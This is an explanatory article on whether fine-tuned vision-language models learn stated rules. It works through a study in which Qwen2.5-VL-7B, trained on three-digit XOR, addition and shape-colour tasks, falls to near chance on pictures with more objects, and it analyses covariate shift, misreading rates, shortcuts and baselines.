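# Do fine-tuned vision-language models learn the rule or fit their training data? Tests with changed images and a fixed rule

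## What the test is and what it can show

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers often adapt a pretrained VLM to a particular task by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it further on examples that pair an input with the desired output. On a simple visual logic task, SFT can bring accuracy on new examples close to 100%. A model with that accuracy may be applying the rule behind the task, or it may have learned something else that gives the same answers on the training images. Researchers try to find out which by changing the images while keeping the rule fixed.

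In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures of three handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The correct answer was the XOR of the digits, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. The model scored 99.83% on new pictures of three digits. On pictures with more digits, the rule was the same and the prompt stated it, but the model scored only 46.55% with five digits and 51.95% with seven. Random guessing would score about 50%, since there are only two possible answers.

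### What the training optimises

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the three main parts of a typical recent VLM. A vision encoder turns the image into feature vectors. A mapping network projects those vectors into the space the language model uses for words, producing visual tokens (a token is the unit a language model works in, usually a word or part of one). The language model takes the visual tokens, followed by the prompt's tokens, and generates an answer one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it.

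Some earlier VLMs had a separate text encoder, while newer ones often leave text to the language model itself, according to *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025). LLaVA-1.5 was trained with its vision encoder frozen, whereas Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, projection and language model were trained together. None of these designs has a separate part for storing a list of the digits in the picture or for computing XOR, so if the model does either, it uses weights that also serve other purposes.

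The usual training objective appears in *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025). Write v for the visual tokens, q for the tokens of the question and a₁, a₂, … for the tokens of the correct answer. Training adjusts the weights to lower

loss = −[log p(a₁ | v, q) + log p(a₂ | v, q, a₁) + …],

which is the same as raising the probability of the correct answer. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned with this loss, under its other common name of causal language modelling loss. In the XOR task the answer is a single 0 or 1, so each example contributes little more than a measure of how much probability the model put on the right one of two options. No term in the loss depends on whether the model found three digits, read them correctly or combined them in the right way. This is what "end-to-end" means: supervision reaches only the final answer.

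The prompt states the rule in the same words in every training example ("y is the XOR of these binary digits"), so this sentence does not distinguish examples whose answer is 1 from those whose answer is 0. A model whose output did not depend on the sentence could reach the same training loss as one that followed it.

### A task whose answers follow from a stated rule

Chen and colleagues call this kind of problem a visual deductive reasoning task. Each example contains an image of several objects, a rule about their properties, and a question asking for the value that follows from them. The answer is a fixed function of what is in the image. For m digits, it is y = n₁ ⊕ n₂ ⊕ … ⊕ nₘ, where ⊕ is XOR, and the same formula applies for every m.

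The XOR task differs from ordinary visual question answering, where a model might be asked which organ looks abnormal in a radiograph. Nobody can write down the function that maps the pixels to that answer, the function varies from one question to the next, and the prompt does not contain it. If accuracy falls on radiographs from another hospital, it is hard to tell whether the relation between image and answer stayed the same. With XOR, the relation is known to stay the same because the experimenter computes every label from the rule. The task also differs from older benchmarks for neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic. Those benchmarks often supply each object as a separate, neatly cropped image and leave the system to infer the rule from data.

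This control narrows the test's scope. Chen and colleagues use "reasoning robustness" only for the ability to apply a fixed, explicitly stated rule when the images change in controlled ways. A model could fail at that and still be useful on radiographs, or succeed and not be useful on them.

### What a high score on held-out images can hide

A score of 99.83% on new pictures is not enough to show that the model learned the rule, because those pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures. They used different handwriting samples, but still three to an image. Chen and colleagues also chose which version of the model to keep by its loss on validation pictures of the same kind. Testing on such pictures can reveal whether a model has memorised individual images, but not whether it relies on a regularity that all the images share.

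A set of visual puzzles called RAVEN had such a regularity. The puzzles follow Raven's progressive matrices, a test of human abstract reasoning. Each shows a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing, and the solver must choose the missing panel from eight candidates. In the simplest layout, each panel contains one object with a shape, a size and a colour. Each attribute follows a rule along the rows, such as staying constant or rising by a fixed step, and the solver must infer these rules from the grid.

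*Towards Learning to Reason*, by Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, describes how RAVEN's answer choices gave away the right answer. The program that generated RAVEN made each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large red triangle, the wrong candidates might include a large red square, a small red triangle and a large blue triangle. Triangles, large objects and red objects will therefore tend to be the most common among the eight candidates. Anyone who picks the most common shape, size and color gets the large red triangle without looking at the grid.

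In both the training and held-out puzzles of RAVEN, the right answer can be picked out because it has the most common attribute values among the candidates, so a model could score highly without using the question. The corrected version, I-RAVEN, generates the candidates with an attribute bisection tree, which balances the attribute values so that the right answer no longer stands out. This removes the advantage of relying on the most common values without hurting a model that worked out the rules from the grid.

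A model can score well on some of the corrected I-RAVEN puzzles without comparing rows. Hersche and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model kept high accuracy on some multi-object layouts when it saw only the last row of the grid. They therefore ran their own tests only on the single-object layout.

### Same rule, different images

The name for a change in the images that leaves the rule alone is covariate shift. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, define it as a situation where the distribution of inputs differs between training and test while the conditional distribution of outputs given inputs does not. With x for the input and y for the correct answer:

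p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x).

In the XOR task, p(y | x) puts probability 1 on the XOR of the digits in the picture and 0 on the other answer. Going from three digits to five changes which pictures occur but doesn't change p(y | x).

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, list a change of rule separately, as a shift in p(y | x). If the test labels switched from XOR to AND, which is 1 only when every digit is 1, the correct answer for a picture of 1, 0, 0 would change from 1 in training to 0 in the test. A model that had learned XOR perfectly would get it wrong, so the error would not show how well the model had learned XOR.

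Under covariate shift, by contrast, a model that has the rule still does at least as well on average as any other model. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), which credits the first analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper, compares the average log-probability that the true conditional distribution gives to the answer with the average that any other model gives. The first average minus the second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is never negative. The inequality holds at each input x separately, so it does not depend on which inputs are most common in the test. For an exact rule like XOR, the true conditional distribution has zero loss on every picture, with any number of digits.

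The converse need not hold, because the true rule is one of many functions that reach the minimum training loss. That loss is an average over p_train(x), so a model's answers on pictures that never occur in training don't affect it. This is harmless in some settings, such as the linear regression Tian works through. There, the training data fix a small number of coefficients, and the excess error on the shifted inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number n of training examples grows. There is no such guarantee for a network with seven billion parameters trained on rows of three digits.

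How much freedom the model has depends on the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs that have non-zero probability. Imagine a training set that contained mostly three-digit pictures and some five-digit ones, with a test on mostly five-digit pictures. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x),

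so that the five-digit examples count for more. Sugiyama and colleagues assume for this purpose that p_train(x) is above zero for every possible input. Fang and colleagues prove why something like that assumption matters. When the training support covers the test support, the weighted loss equals the true test loss for any classifier. When some test inputs lie outside the training support, the weighted loss is strictly smaller than the true test loss, since it leaves out whatever the classifier does on those inputs. Some overlap is therefore not quite enough: full correction needs coverage.

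The step from three digits to five is more extreme than any of the four cases that Fang and colleagues analyse, because the two supports are disjoint. No picture has both exactly three digits and exactly five. Every training picture therefore has p_test(x) = 0 and a weight of zero, so the weighted loss is zero for every model. In practice people estimate the weights, and the estimates need not be exactly zero. *Mandoline* (2021) notes that importance weighting based on logistic regression can still work well with completely disjoint supports if one normalises the weights, and that nearly disjoint supports can be worse, because a handful of training examples then get almost all of the weight. This seems to help little with the digits, because reweighting pictures of three digits does not add any pictures of five.

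Whether the training and test images overlap also depends on how one describes them. If all the digits are recoloured red, no test image matches a training image pixel for pixel, but its string of digits still appeared in training. Adding two digits to each string makes the string new too. The first change tests the model's perception, and the second also tests its grasp of the rule.

The prompt states a rule that covers five digits as plainly as three, so testing outside the training support is fairer here than it would be if the model had to infer the rule from examples. In that case, the training data would not determine the right answer for five digits. Because the training data don't cover five digits, a failure on them is evidence about what this kind of training induces and does not show a limit on what the architecture could compute.

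### Three explanations for a drop

A model will answer correctly for any number of digits if it recognises every digit in the picture, applies XOR to them, and writes the result in a form that the scoring program accepts. If accuracy falls, at least one of these steps has failed, but the accuracy figure alone does not show which.

For XOR it is possible to work out what misreading would cost. One misread digit flips the answer and two cancel out. If a model misreads each digit independently with probability e and applies XOR correctly, its accuracy on m digits is

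½ · (1 + (1 − 2e)^m).

An accuracy of 99.83% on three digits corresponds to an e of about 0.06%. The same e on five digits gives 99.7%, far above 46.55%, so misreading at the rate seen in training cannot explain the result. But the rate might rise with longer rows, and a model that misread one digit in four would score only 51.6% on five digits even if it applied the XOR rule perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that the pretrained model reads longer rows less reliably, so ruling out this explanation requires measuring the misreading rate on those rows.

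Output format is the easiest of the three to overlook. A model may give a correct answer with extra words around it, or in a notation that the scoring program does not recognise. Chen and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt when they asked a model to list the digits, partly so that they could extract the result from its text. In a related task, adding two handwritten numbers, longer numbers lead to sums with more digits than any answer in training, so the length of the correct output changes along with the image. If most XOR outputs had been unreadable and counted as wrong, accuracy would have fallen well below 50%. The scores of 46.55% and 51.95% suggest that most answers were readable but had little relation to the correct ones, although a few could have been unreadable.

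Work on other visual tasks suggests that errors on a reasoning benchmark can come from perception, so the type of task is not a safe guide to the type of error. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, studied puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), where the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new one. They had a VLM describe each image in words, one image at a time so that no description could give away the rule, and then had a model solve the puzzle given the descriptions. The same VLM did significantly better this way than with the images alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one solved the puzzles, the pair did nearly as well as the strong model working alone. From the models' written reasoning, the researchers traced about 80% of failures to errors in perception.

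That 80% may somewhat overestimate what better perception would fix, because Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception comes first. A puzzle on which the model misread a shape counts as a perception error even if the model would have inferred the wrong rule anyway.

Intervening on one ability at a time avoids part of this problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tested two kinds of help on questions that a VLM had answered wrongly. In the first, a stronger model described the image without seeing the question, and the original VLM tried again with that description. The share of errors this corrected is the perceptual headroom. In the second, the original VLM wrote the description and a stronger model did the reasoning. The share of errors this corrected is the reasoning headroom. The two shares can overlap,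 since either kind of help may correct the same error.

Across four VLMs and 17 benchmarks, whether a model had more to gain from better perception or better reasoning depended on both the model and the benchmark. On MME, a general benchmark, two Qwen models had more to gain from better reasoning, while Gemma-3-27B had much more to gain from better perception. On MathVista, usually regarded as a test of mathematical reasoning, all four models had more to gain from better perception. If models also differ in this way on rule-following tasks, the cause of a performance drop in one VLM is a poor guide to the cause in another.

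Perception errors don't explain every failure either. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry problems, models given verified captions solved a substantial fraction of the problems they had previously failed, but still failed the rest. Hersche and colleagues ruled out image-reading errors on the I-RAVEN puzzles by giving language models the attribute values as text. In these 2024 tests, GPT-4 scored 93.2% and Llama-3 70B scored 85.0%, with a marked weakness on rules that involve addition or subtraction.

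Reading the image and reasoning about it are easier to separate in tasks with a stated rule than in physics problems. The experimenter knows the exact list of digits in every picture, and so can score the reading of the digits and the final answer separately, or give a correct list to whatever does the reasoning.

### Why keeping accuracy is weaker evidence

If accuracy holds up when the images change, the model may be applying the rule, or it may be relying on something else that the shift left unchanged. For example, there are only eight strings of three binary digits, so a model that had memorized the right answer for each would pass a test on red digits just as well as a model that computes XOR.

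More often, the alternative to the rule is a statistical feature, a property of the example that correlates with the answer without determining it. Chen and colleagues suspect that such features explain their own result, and similar features also occur in text-only logic puzzles. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) measured how much VLMs rely on the scene when they answer whether an object is in a photograph. The scene is a statistical feature because some objects usually appear together. The researchers erased an object from the photograph, left the objects that usually appear with it, and asked whether the erased object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph. They calculated the model's reliance on the scene as its error rate on questions about erased objects minus its error rate on the control questions.

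Suppose each model has one constant error rate on questions where the scene misleads and another on ordinary questions. Its overall error is then its error on ordinary questions plus its reliance (the difference between the two rates) multiplied by the proportion of misleading questions. In test sets that ask about random objects, that proportion was about 2%. A reliance of 40 percentage points would add less than one point to a model's overall error on those test sets, but 32 points on a test set where 80% of the questions mislead. Across 18 models, Mohammad and Younis found almost no relation between the ranking on random objects and the ranking on absent objects that the scene suggests (a rank correlation of −0.15).

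The choice of shift therefore determines which alternatives to the rule a test can detect. Recolouring the digits cannot reveal that a model is using eight stored answers instead of the rule, but adding digits can, because the stored answers cover only three-digit strings and not five-digit ones.

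## Digits and shapes: training on few objects, testing on more

The XOR experiment is one of three in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures with few objects and tested it on pictures with more. The other two use different rules, so the outcome is less likely to depend on something specific to XOR.

### The three rules

The XOR task goes by the name MNLogic. For a picture of 1, 0, 1 the answer is 0.

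In MNAdd, the picture shows two rows of handwritten digits, this time from 0 to 9. Each row is a number, and the answer is the sum of the two. For 640 above 280, the answer is 920. Each version is named for the number of digits in one row, so the three-digit version has six digits in the picture, and the five- and seven-digit versions have ten and fourteen.

In KandLogic, the picture contains squares, triangles and circles in red, blue or yellow. The answer is True if all objects of the same shape have the same colour. Two red squares and a blue circle give True. If one of the squares were yellow, the answer would be False. With sᵢ for the shape of object i and cᵢ for its colour, the rule is

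y = AND over all pairs i < j of (sᵢ ≠ sⱼ or cᵢ = cⱼ).

A single pair that matches in shape but not in colour makes the answer False. Three objects form 3 pairs, five form 10, and seven form 21.

Addition has a formula of the same kind once the numbers are in binary. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the bits in position i and kᵢ is the carry into that position, then

sum bit = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ kᵢ, and next carry = (aᵢ AND bᵢ) OR ((aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ) AND kᵢ),

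starting from the lowest position with a carry of 0. The same two expressions apply at every position, so they define the sum for numbers of any length. The prompts that Chen and colleagues gave the VLM contain only English versions of the rules, such as "Y is the sum of these two numbers".

The prompts also state the number of objects. The three-digit XOR prompt begins with the statement that the image shows 3 handwritten binary digits, so an accurate prompt for five digits has to differ from every prompt in training. The correct count should help a model that follows the rule, because it gives the number of digits to look for. But a model fine-tuned only on prompts with a 3 in that position may be affected by the unfamiliar wording, which could explain some of the drop. Leaving the count out of the prompts in both training and testing would remove this doubt.

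### Building the pictures

The pictures come from rsbench, a set of configurable generators that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) released with *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They wanted to study reasoning shortcuts, where a system gets the right answers while misidentifying the objects. One of their examples is the XOR of two digits. A system that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still answers every picture correctly, because the two mistakes cancel. With an odd number of digits, the same swap would make every answer wrong. All the rows in MNLogic have an odd number of digits, so this particular shortcut cannot produce a high score there.

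The tasks share their names with tasks in rsbench but differ from them. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the usual MNAdd as a sum of single digits, such as 3 and 4, with no carrying between columns. Their MNLogic generator normally draws a random logical formula, although a user can supply a specific one. Their Kand-Logic shows at least two images per question and by default asks whether the same number of objects share a colour or a shape in each image. Scores from the Kand-Logic version with one image and a different rule are therefore not comparable with published scores on the original.

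For each task and size, Chen and colleagues generated 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 3,000 test samples. They drew the digits at random from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and also chose the shapes and colours in KandLogic at random.

Ten thousand training pictures cover some of these tasks much better than others. In XOR, each of the eight possible strings of three binary digits should appear in about 1,250 pictures. KandLogic has nine kinds of object (three shapes in three colours), which makes 165 possible combinations of three objects if position doesn't matter. If the objects are drawn uniformly at random, even the rarest combinations, those with three identical objects, would each appear about 14 times. A model could therefore get close to 100% on either task by storing one answer per combination. MNAdd, however, has a million possible pairs of three-digit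 numbers, including those with leading zeros, and the training pictures can show at most 1% of them. Nearly every test picture therefore contains a pair that the model did not see in training.

### Training and scoring

Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each task on the smallest pictures, using a single 80 GB A100 graphics processor. They kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) with the lowest validation loss. They tested the models at a sampling temperature of 10⁻⁶, at which a model almost always produces its most probable token.

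Chen, Vergari and Zhao do not specify whether training changed all seven billion weights or only a small added set. Their public code repository, *VLC*, requires peft, a library for training small sets of added weights, and bitsandbytes, which stores numbers at reduced precision. As a rule of thumb, ordinary training of every weight takes about 16 bytes per weight, or over 110 GB for a model of this size, which would not fit on the processor they used. They probably used one of these ways to save memory. If they trained only a small set of added weights, the results do not show what full training would have done.

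The baseline was the pretrained model without fine-tuning. Its prompt included five worked examples to show the form of the answer, while the fine-tuned models received none. Neither the baseline nor the fine-tuned models had to write out intermediate steps. The fine-tuned models completed the smallest test sets in 38 to 50 seconds, or about 13 to 17 milliseconds per picture, which is enough time to generate little more than the answer.

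### The scores

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Small" stands for the size used in training: three objects, or two three-digit numbers.

| Task | Model | Small | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd | Pretrained | 26.99 | 6.95 | 1.85 |
| MNAdd | Fine-tuned | 79.65 | 2.53 | 1.35 |
| MNLogic | Pretrained | 71.73 | 49.51 | 50.05 |
| MNLogic | Fine-tuned | 99.83 | 46.55 | 51.95 |
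| KandLogic | Pretrained | 65.05 | 62.11 | 66.60 |
| KandLogic | Fine-tuned | 99.97 | 64.28 | 57.76 |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy over the three tasks from 54.59% to 93.15% on images with the same number of objects as in training. On images with more objects, average accuracy fell slightly, from 39.52% to 37.79% with five objects and from 39.50% to 37.02% with seven.

With 3,000 test pictures, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points from the random choice of pictures. Chance could therefore explain some of the differences between the pretrained and fine-tuned models on pictures with more objects, including the fine-tuned model's small leads on seven-digit XOR and five-object KandLogic. But fine-tuning also cut accuracy from 6.95% to 2.53% on five-digit addition and from 66.60% to 57.76% on seven-object KandLogic, and these losses are much too large to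 be chance. In these two cases, fine-tuning seems to have replaced something that worked a little better.

The 46.55% accuracy on five-digit XOR is also odd, because it is almost four standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing. Either a few per cent of the answers were unreadable, or the model's answers depend on the digits in a way that makes them slightly less accurate than chance on rows of five.

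Chen and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned models learned only statistical features. That is easy to believe for XOR and KandLogic, where the small pictures allow so few combinations, but it fits MNAdd less well. The sum of two three-digit numbers can take 1,999 values, and a feature that only correlates with the sum would rarely give the exact one. A model that gets 79.65% of unseen sums exactly right must be doing something close to addition. It must also be reading the digits, even though the training labels didn't identify them. When the researchers asked the pretrained model only to read the two numbers, it got both right in 54.49% of the small pictures. Since a correct sum nearly always requires reading all six digits correctly, training on sums alone seems to have improved the model's reading too.

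The MNAdd model is best described as having learned to add numbers of the length it was trained on. Whether that counts as learning part of the rule depends partly on the definition, but the answer matters little for robustness, because accuracy fell to 2.53% when each row had only two more digits.

### How much accuracy misreading should cost

As with XOR, we can estimate how far misreading alone should lower accuracy on MNAdd. Chen and colleagues do not include this calculation in their paper.

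Suppose the fine-tuned model always adds correctly and misreads each digit independently with probability e. If the sum is right only when all the digits are, the score on six digits gives

(1 − e)⁶ = 0.7965, so e ≈ 3.7%.

If the model misread digits at the same rate e, its accuracy should be (1 − e)¹⁰ ≈ 68% on ten digits and (1 − e)¹⁴ ≈ 59% on fourteen. The measured scores are 2.53% and 1.35%. For misreading alone to explain the 2.53%, the model would have to misread about 31% of the digits in the ten-digit pictures, over eight times the rate in the six-digit pictures.

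The calculation ignores misreadings that cancel, as when one digit is read one too high and the digit below it one too low. These seem to be rare. When Chen and colleagues passed the pretrained model's readings to an exact adding program, the sum was right for 54.62% of the small pictures, only 0.13 percentage points more than the share for which the model read both numbers correctly.

The assumption that errors are independent and equally common in all sizes is more doubtful. It can be checked against the researchers' tests of reading alone, which asked for the two numbers instead of their sum. They tested the pretrained model and a version fine-tuned on small pictures to read out the numbers. In the next table, the figures in brackets are the calculation's predictions from each model's score on six digits.

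| MNAdd, % correct | 6 digits | 10 digits | 14 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, pretrained | 26.99 | 6.95 (11) | 1.85 (5) |
| Sum, fine-tuned on sums | 79.65 | 2.53 (68) | 1.35 (59) |
| Both numbers, pretrained | 54.49 | 57.76 (36) | 52.06 (24) |
| Both numbers, fine-tuned on reading | 86.46 | 68.32 (78) | 53.07 (71) |

The predictions for reading are not very accurate and err in both directions. The pretrained model reads ten digits about as well as six, which suggests that many of its errors affect whole pictures rather than building up digit by digit. The model fine-tuned on reading loses accuracy faster than predicted. So 68% and 59% are only rough estimates. Even so, the worst reading prediction is off by a factor of about two, whereas the prediction for the model fine-tuned on sums is off by a factor of 27 on ten digits and 44 on fourteen.

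The pretrained model's sums are also worse than predicted, but only by factors of about 1.6 and 2.5. That model was already poor at addition with six digits, and it got worse at roughly the rate expected if small errors were accumulating, without the sudden collapse seen after fine-tuning.

These figures make it unlikely that misreading explains most of the drop. They don't rule it out, because the reading scores come from the pretrained model and a model trained to read, not from the model trained on sums. Training on sums might have fitted that model's reading so closely to rows of three that it fails on rows of five. The fine-tuning would still have caused the weakness, but the weakness would be in perception.

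For KandLogic, a score of 99.97% means about one error in 3,000 pictures. A misread object doesn't always change the answer, so the model could be misreading more objects than the score suggests. If only one misread object in ten changed the answer, the model would be misreading about one object in a thousand. At that rate, accuracy on pictures with five objects would be about 99.5% even if every misreading counted as a wrong answer, but the measured score was 64.28%.

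### What counts as chance in KandLogic

Guessing gives 50% on XOR for rows of any length, but KandLogic has no fixed baseline, because a picture with more objects is more likely to contain a pair that breaks the rule. If the generator draws every shape and colour uniformly and doesn't filter the pictures, the answer is True for about 46% of pictures with three objects, 8% with five and 1% with seven. A model that always answered False would then score 54%, 92% and 99%.

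Chen and colleagues do not report the proportion of True answers in their data, so it is unclear whether the generator balanced the True and False labels. Another of their results suggests that it did, at least for three objects. ViperGPT, a system that answers by writing and running a program, scored 50.18% and 50.20% on two altered versions of the three-object test set, as it would if it gave the same answer to every picture and about half the labels were True.

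If the larger sets are also balanced between True and False, 64.28% on five objects is well above chance, and the fine-tuned model has kept some ability to tell the two apart. If they are not balanced, the score is much worse than the model would get by always answering False. Either way, the score is consistent with the claim that the model does not apply the rule to larger pictures. Separate scores for True and False pictures would show whether it can still partly distinguish them.

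The small KandLogic pictures could also mislead a model in a specific way. When three objects all have different shapes, the answer is True whatever their colours, since no two objects can break the rule. Under uniform draws, almost half of all the True pictures with three objects are of this kind. With five objects there are none, because only three shapes exist and any picture with four or more objects must repeat one. A model that had learned to answer True mainly when every object had a different shape would therefore get many three-object pictures right but lose its best cue on larger ones. Whether the fine-tuned model relies on this cue is unknown.

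### Longer sums need longer answers

MNAdd is the only task whose answer gets longer as the picture grows. Two three-digit numbers add up to at most 1,998, so no training answer had more than four digits. About 99.5% of sums of two random five-digit numbers have at least five digits, as do nearly all sums of two seven-digit numbers. A model might read and add correctly and still fail because fine-tuning had taught it to stop after four digits.

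This cannot be the full explanation, because a model that never wrote more than four digits could score at most about 0.5% on the five-digit test. The fine-tuned model scored 2.53%, or about 76 pictures out of 3,000. On the seven-digit test it got about 40 right, and nearly all of those answers must have had seven or eight digits. So the model sometimes writes a correct number that is longer than any it was trained to write. Only the outputs themselves could show how many of its wrong answers were too short. Scoring each digit separately would help distinguish a model that writes the right digits but stops early from one that writes the wrong digits.

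Addition is also difficult because the model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. In 640 + 280, the first digit of the answer is 9 rather than 8 because of a carry from the middle column, so the model has to compute that carry before it writes the first digit. A model trained to write only the final answer has to do this internally. Carries can travel further across seven columns, and training on three columns includes no examples of these longer chains.

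For these reasons, MNAdd has the largest fall in accuracy but is the hardest of the three tasks to interpret. Accuracy also falls on XOR and KandLogic, where answer length is not a problem.

### What one size of training picture leaves open

The models were fine-tuned on images with only one number of objects, so training did not favor a method that also works for other numbers. Training on a mixture of two, three and four digits would have done more to encourage such a method. The model might still have failed on five or seven digits, but that would have been more surprising.

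A simpler control would be to fine-tune the same model on five-digit pictures and test it on new ones. A score of nearly 100% would show that this training method can teach five-digit XOR, and the score of 46.55% would then clearly be a failure to carry the rule over from three digits. If the model scored lower, part of the drop would come from five-digit XOR being harder. Chen and colleagues include training sets for five and seven objects in the released data, so the control would be easy to run, but the checkpoints they list were all trained on the smallest number of objects.

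Model size is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues tested pretrained models from 3 to 32 billion parameters on the five-object versions. Larger models did better on addition and KandLogic but stayed around 50% on XOR. These models were not fine-tuned, so the test did not measure whether a larger model would carry over more of what it learns from pictures with few objects.

Choosing the checkpoint by validation loss also favours small pictures. Once a model is nearly perfect on three digits, its validation loss hardly changes, but its behaviour on five digits may still be changing, and this method gives no preference to a checkpoint that does well on five. The method is fair for testing what ordinary fine-tuning produces, since a developer who has only three-digit pictures cannot select in any other way. To test whether this kind of training can ever arrive at the rule, it would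 be better to measure accuracy on larger pictures throughout training, including well after the model has mastered the small ones.

The pretrained model was given five worked examples and the fine-tuned model none, which complicates the comparison between them. If the examples for the five-digit test included five-digit pictures, they showed what a question and answer of that size look like, which could account for part of the pretrained model's lead on five-digit sums. The most important comparison is between the fine-tuned model's own scores on small and large pictures, and the examples don't affect it because that model had none in either test.

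### Five seeds, one training run

Chen and colleagues report every score as an average over five random seeds, with a standard deviation. For the pretrained and fine-tuned models, no deviation is above 0.24 points, and three of the nine fine-tuned scores have a deviation of 0.00. A reader could easily conclude from this that five separately trained models all failed in the same way.

However, Chen and colleagues set the five seeds in the evaluation scripts and list only one end-to-end checkpoint for each task. They repeated each test five times, and at a temperature of 10⁻⁶ a model gives almost the same answers each time. The deviations therefore show how repeatable the test is for one trained model. They don't include variation from the choice of test pictures, which is several times larger for most of the scores, or differences between training runs.

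Differences between runs could matter a good deal. Two runs that see the same pictures in a different order might both reach 99.8% on three digits and still treat five digits differently, because the training loss does not constrain what a model does with five. We can't tell from the published figures whether XOR runs vary widely, for example from 47% to 60%, or all end near 50%.

Chen and colleagues claim that fine-tuning does not reliably teach a model the rule, and one run per task is fairly strong evidence for this. They trained on three different rules, and accuracy collapsed each time, in two cases from near-perfect scores. If this kind of training usually produced a rule that carried over to more objects, three failures out of three would be unlikely. But three runs, each on a different rule, are too few to estimate how often such training succeeds, either overall or for any one rule.

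## XOR: why three digits do not determine the rule

On XOR, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from near-perfect on three digits to chance on five and seven. XOR is the simplest of the three rules, so one can work out exactly what the training pictures determined and what they left open.

Computer scientists call the XOR of a row of bits its parity, because it depends only on whether the number of ones is odd or even. One can compute it by reading the row from left to right, starting with 0 and flipping the result at each 1. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a method that misses even one bit is no better than guessing on random rows.

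### A table with eight rows

Apart from differences in handwriting, this is everything the XOR training set contains:

| Digits | Number of ones | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 3 | 1 |

A model that reads the digits and looks up the answer in this table fits all 10,000 training pictures. A million pictures would only repeat the same eight rows.

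Many methods agree with the table but give different answers on longer rows. The next table gives the percentage of random strings that some of these methods would get right if every digit were read correctly, alongside the fine-tuned model's scores.

| Method | Three digits | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of all the digits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answer 1 if there are exactly 1 or 3 ones | 100 | 96.9 | 82.8 |
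| Answer 1 if there is exactly 1 one, or 3 or more | 100 | 84.4 | 67.2 |
| XOR of the first three digits only | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Eight stored answers, guessing on anything else | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.83 | 46.55 | 51.95 |

The two counting methods do well on five digits because only 6 of the 32 possible strings contain more than three ones. Any method that counts the ones correctly and keeps the answers it learned for counts of 0 to 3 gets at least 26 strings right, or 81%. So the fine-tuned model was not using such a method on five digits, unless it no longer counted accurately on longer rows.

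### What decides the answer on five digits

The three-digit pictures do not determine the right answer for any five-digit string. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 32 five-digit strings. All of them fit the training data equally well, and only one is XOR.

A model's inductive bias determines which of these labellings it learns. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one function rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. In a fine-tuned VLM, it comes from the architecture, the training procedure and the pretrained weights, and the prompt can also matter. A person who knew what XOR meant would need no five-digit examples, and the model's pretraining data presumably included many descriptions of XOR. But the model scored about 50% on five digits before fine-tuning, so whatever it had learned about XOR didn't let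 it produce the right answer directly, and fine-tuning on three digits had no working five-digit behaviour to build on.

The score of 46.55% is too far below 50% for a model that guesses afresh on each of 3,000 pictures, but a model that always gives the same answer for the same string could score this low by chance. A labelling chosen at random gets 16 of the 32 strings right on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 3 strings, or 9 percentage points. A model with 15 strings right would score about 46.9%.

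### The right rule on the wrong digits

Now take the model in the table that applies XOR correctly to the first three digits and ignores the rest. On five digits, its answer is n₁ ⊕ n₂ ⊕ n₃, while the correct answer is

(n₁ ⊕ n₂ ⊕ n₃) ⊕ (n₄ ⊕ n₅).

The model's answer matches the correct one exactly when n₄ and n₅ are equal. For example, it answers 0 for both 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, but only the first answer is right. The last two digits are equal in half of all random five-digit strings, so the model scores 50%. It also scores 50% on seven digits, because the four digits it ignores contain an even number of ones half the time.

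A chance-level score therefore doesn't show whether a model has no rule or applies the right rule to too few digits. The difference matters when fixing the model, because in the second case it only has to learn to include the remaining digits.

Breaking accuracy down by whether the last two digits are equal would distinguish a model that uses only the first three digits from one that guesses. The first-three model scores 100% when the last two digits are equal and 0% when they differ, while a model that guesses scores about 50% in both cases.

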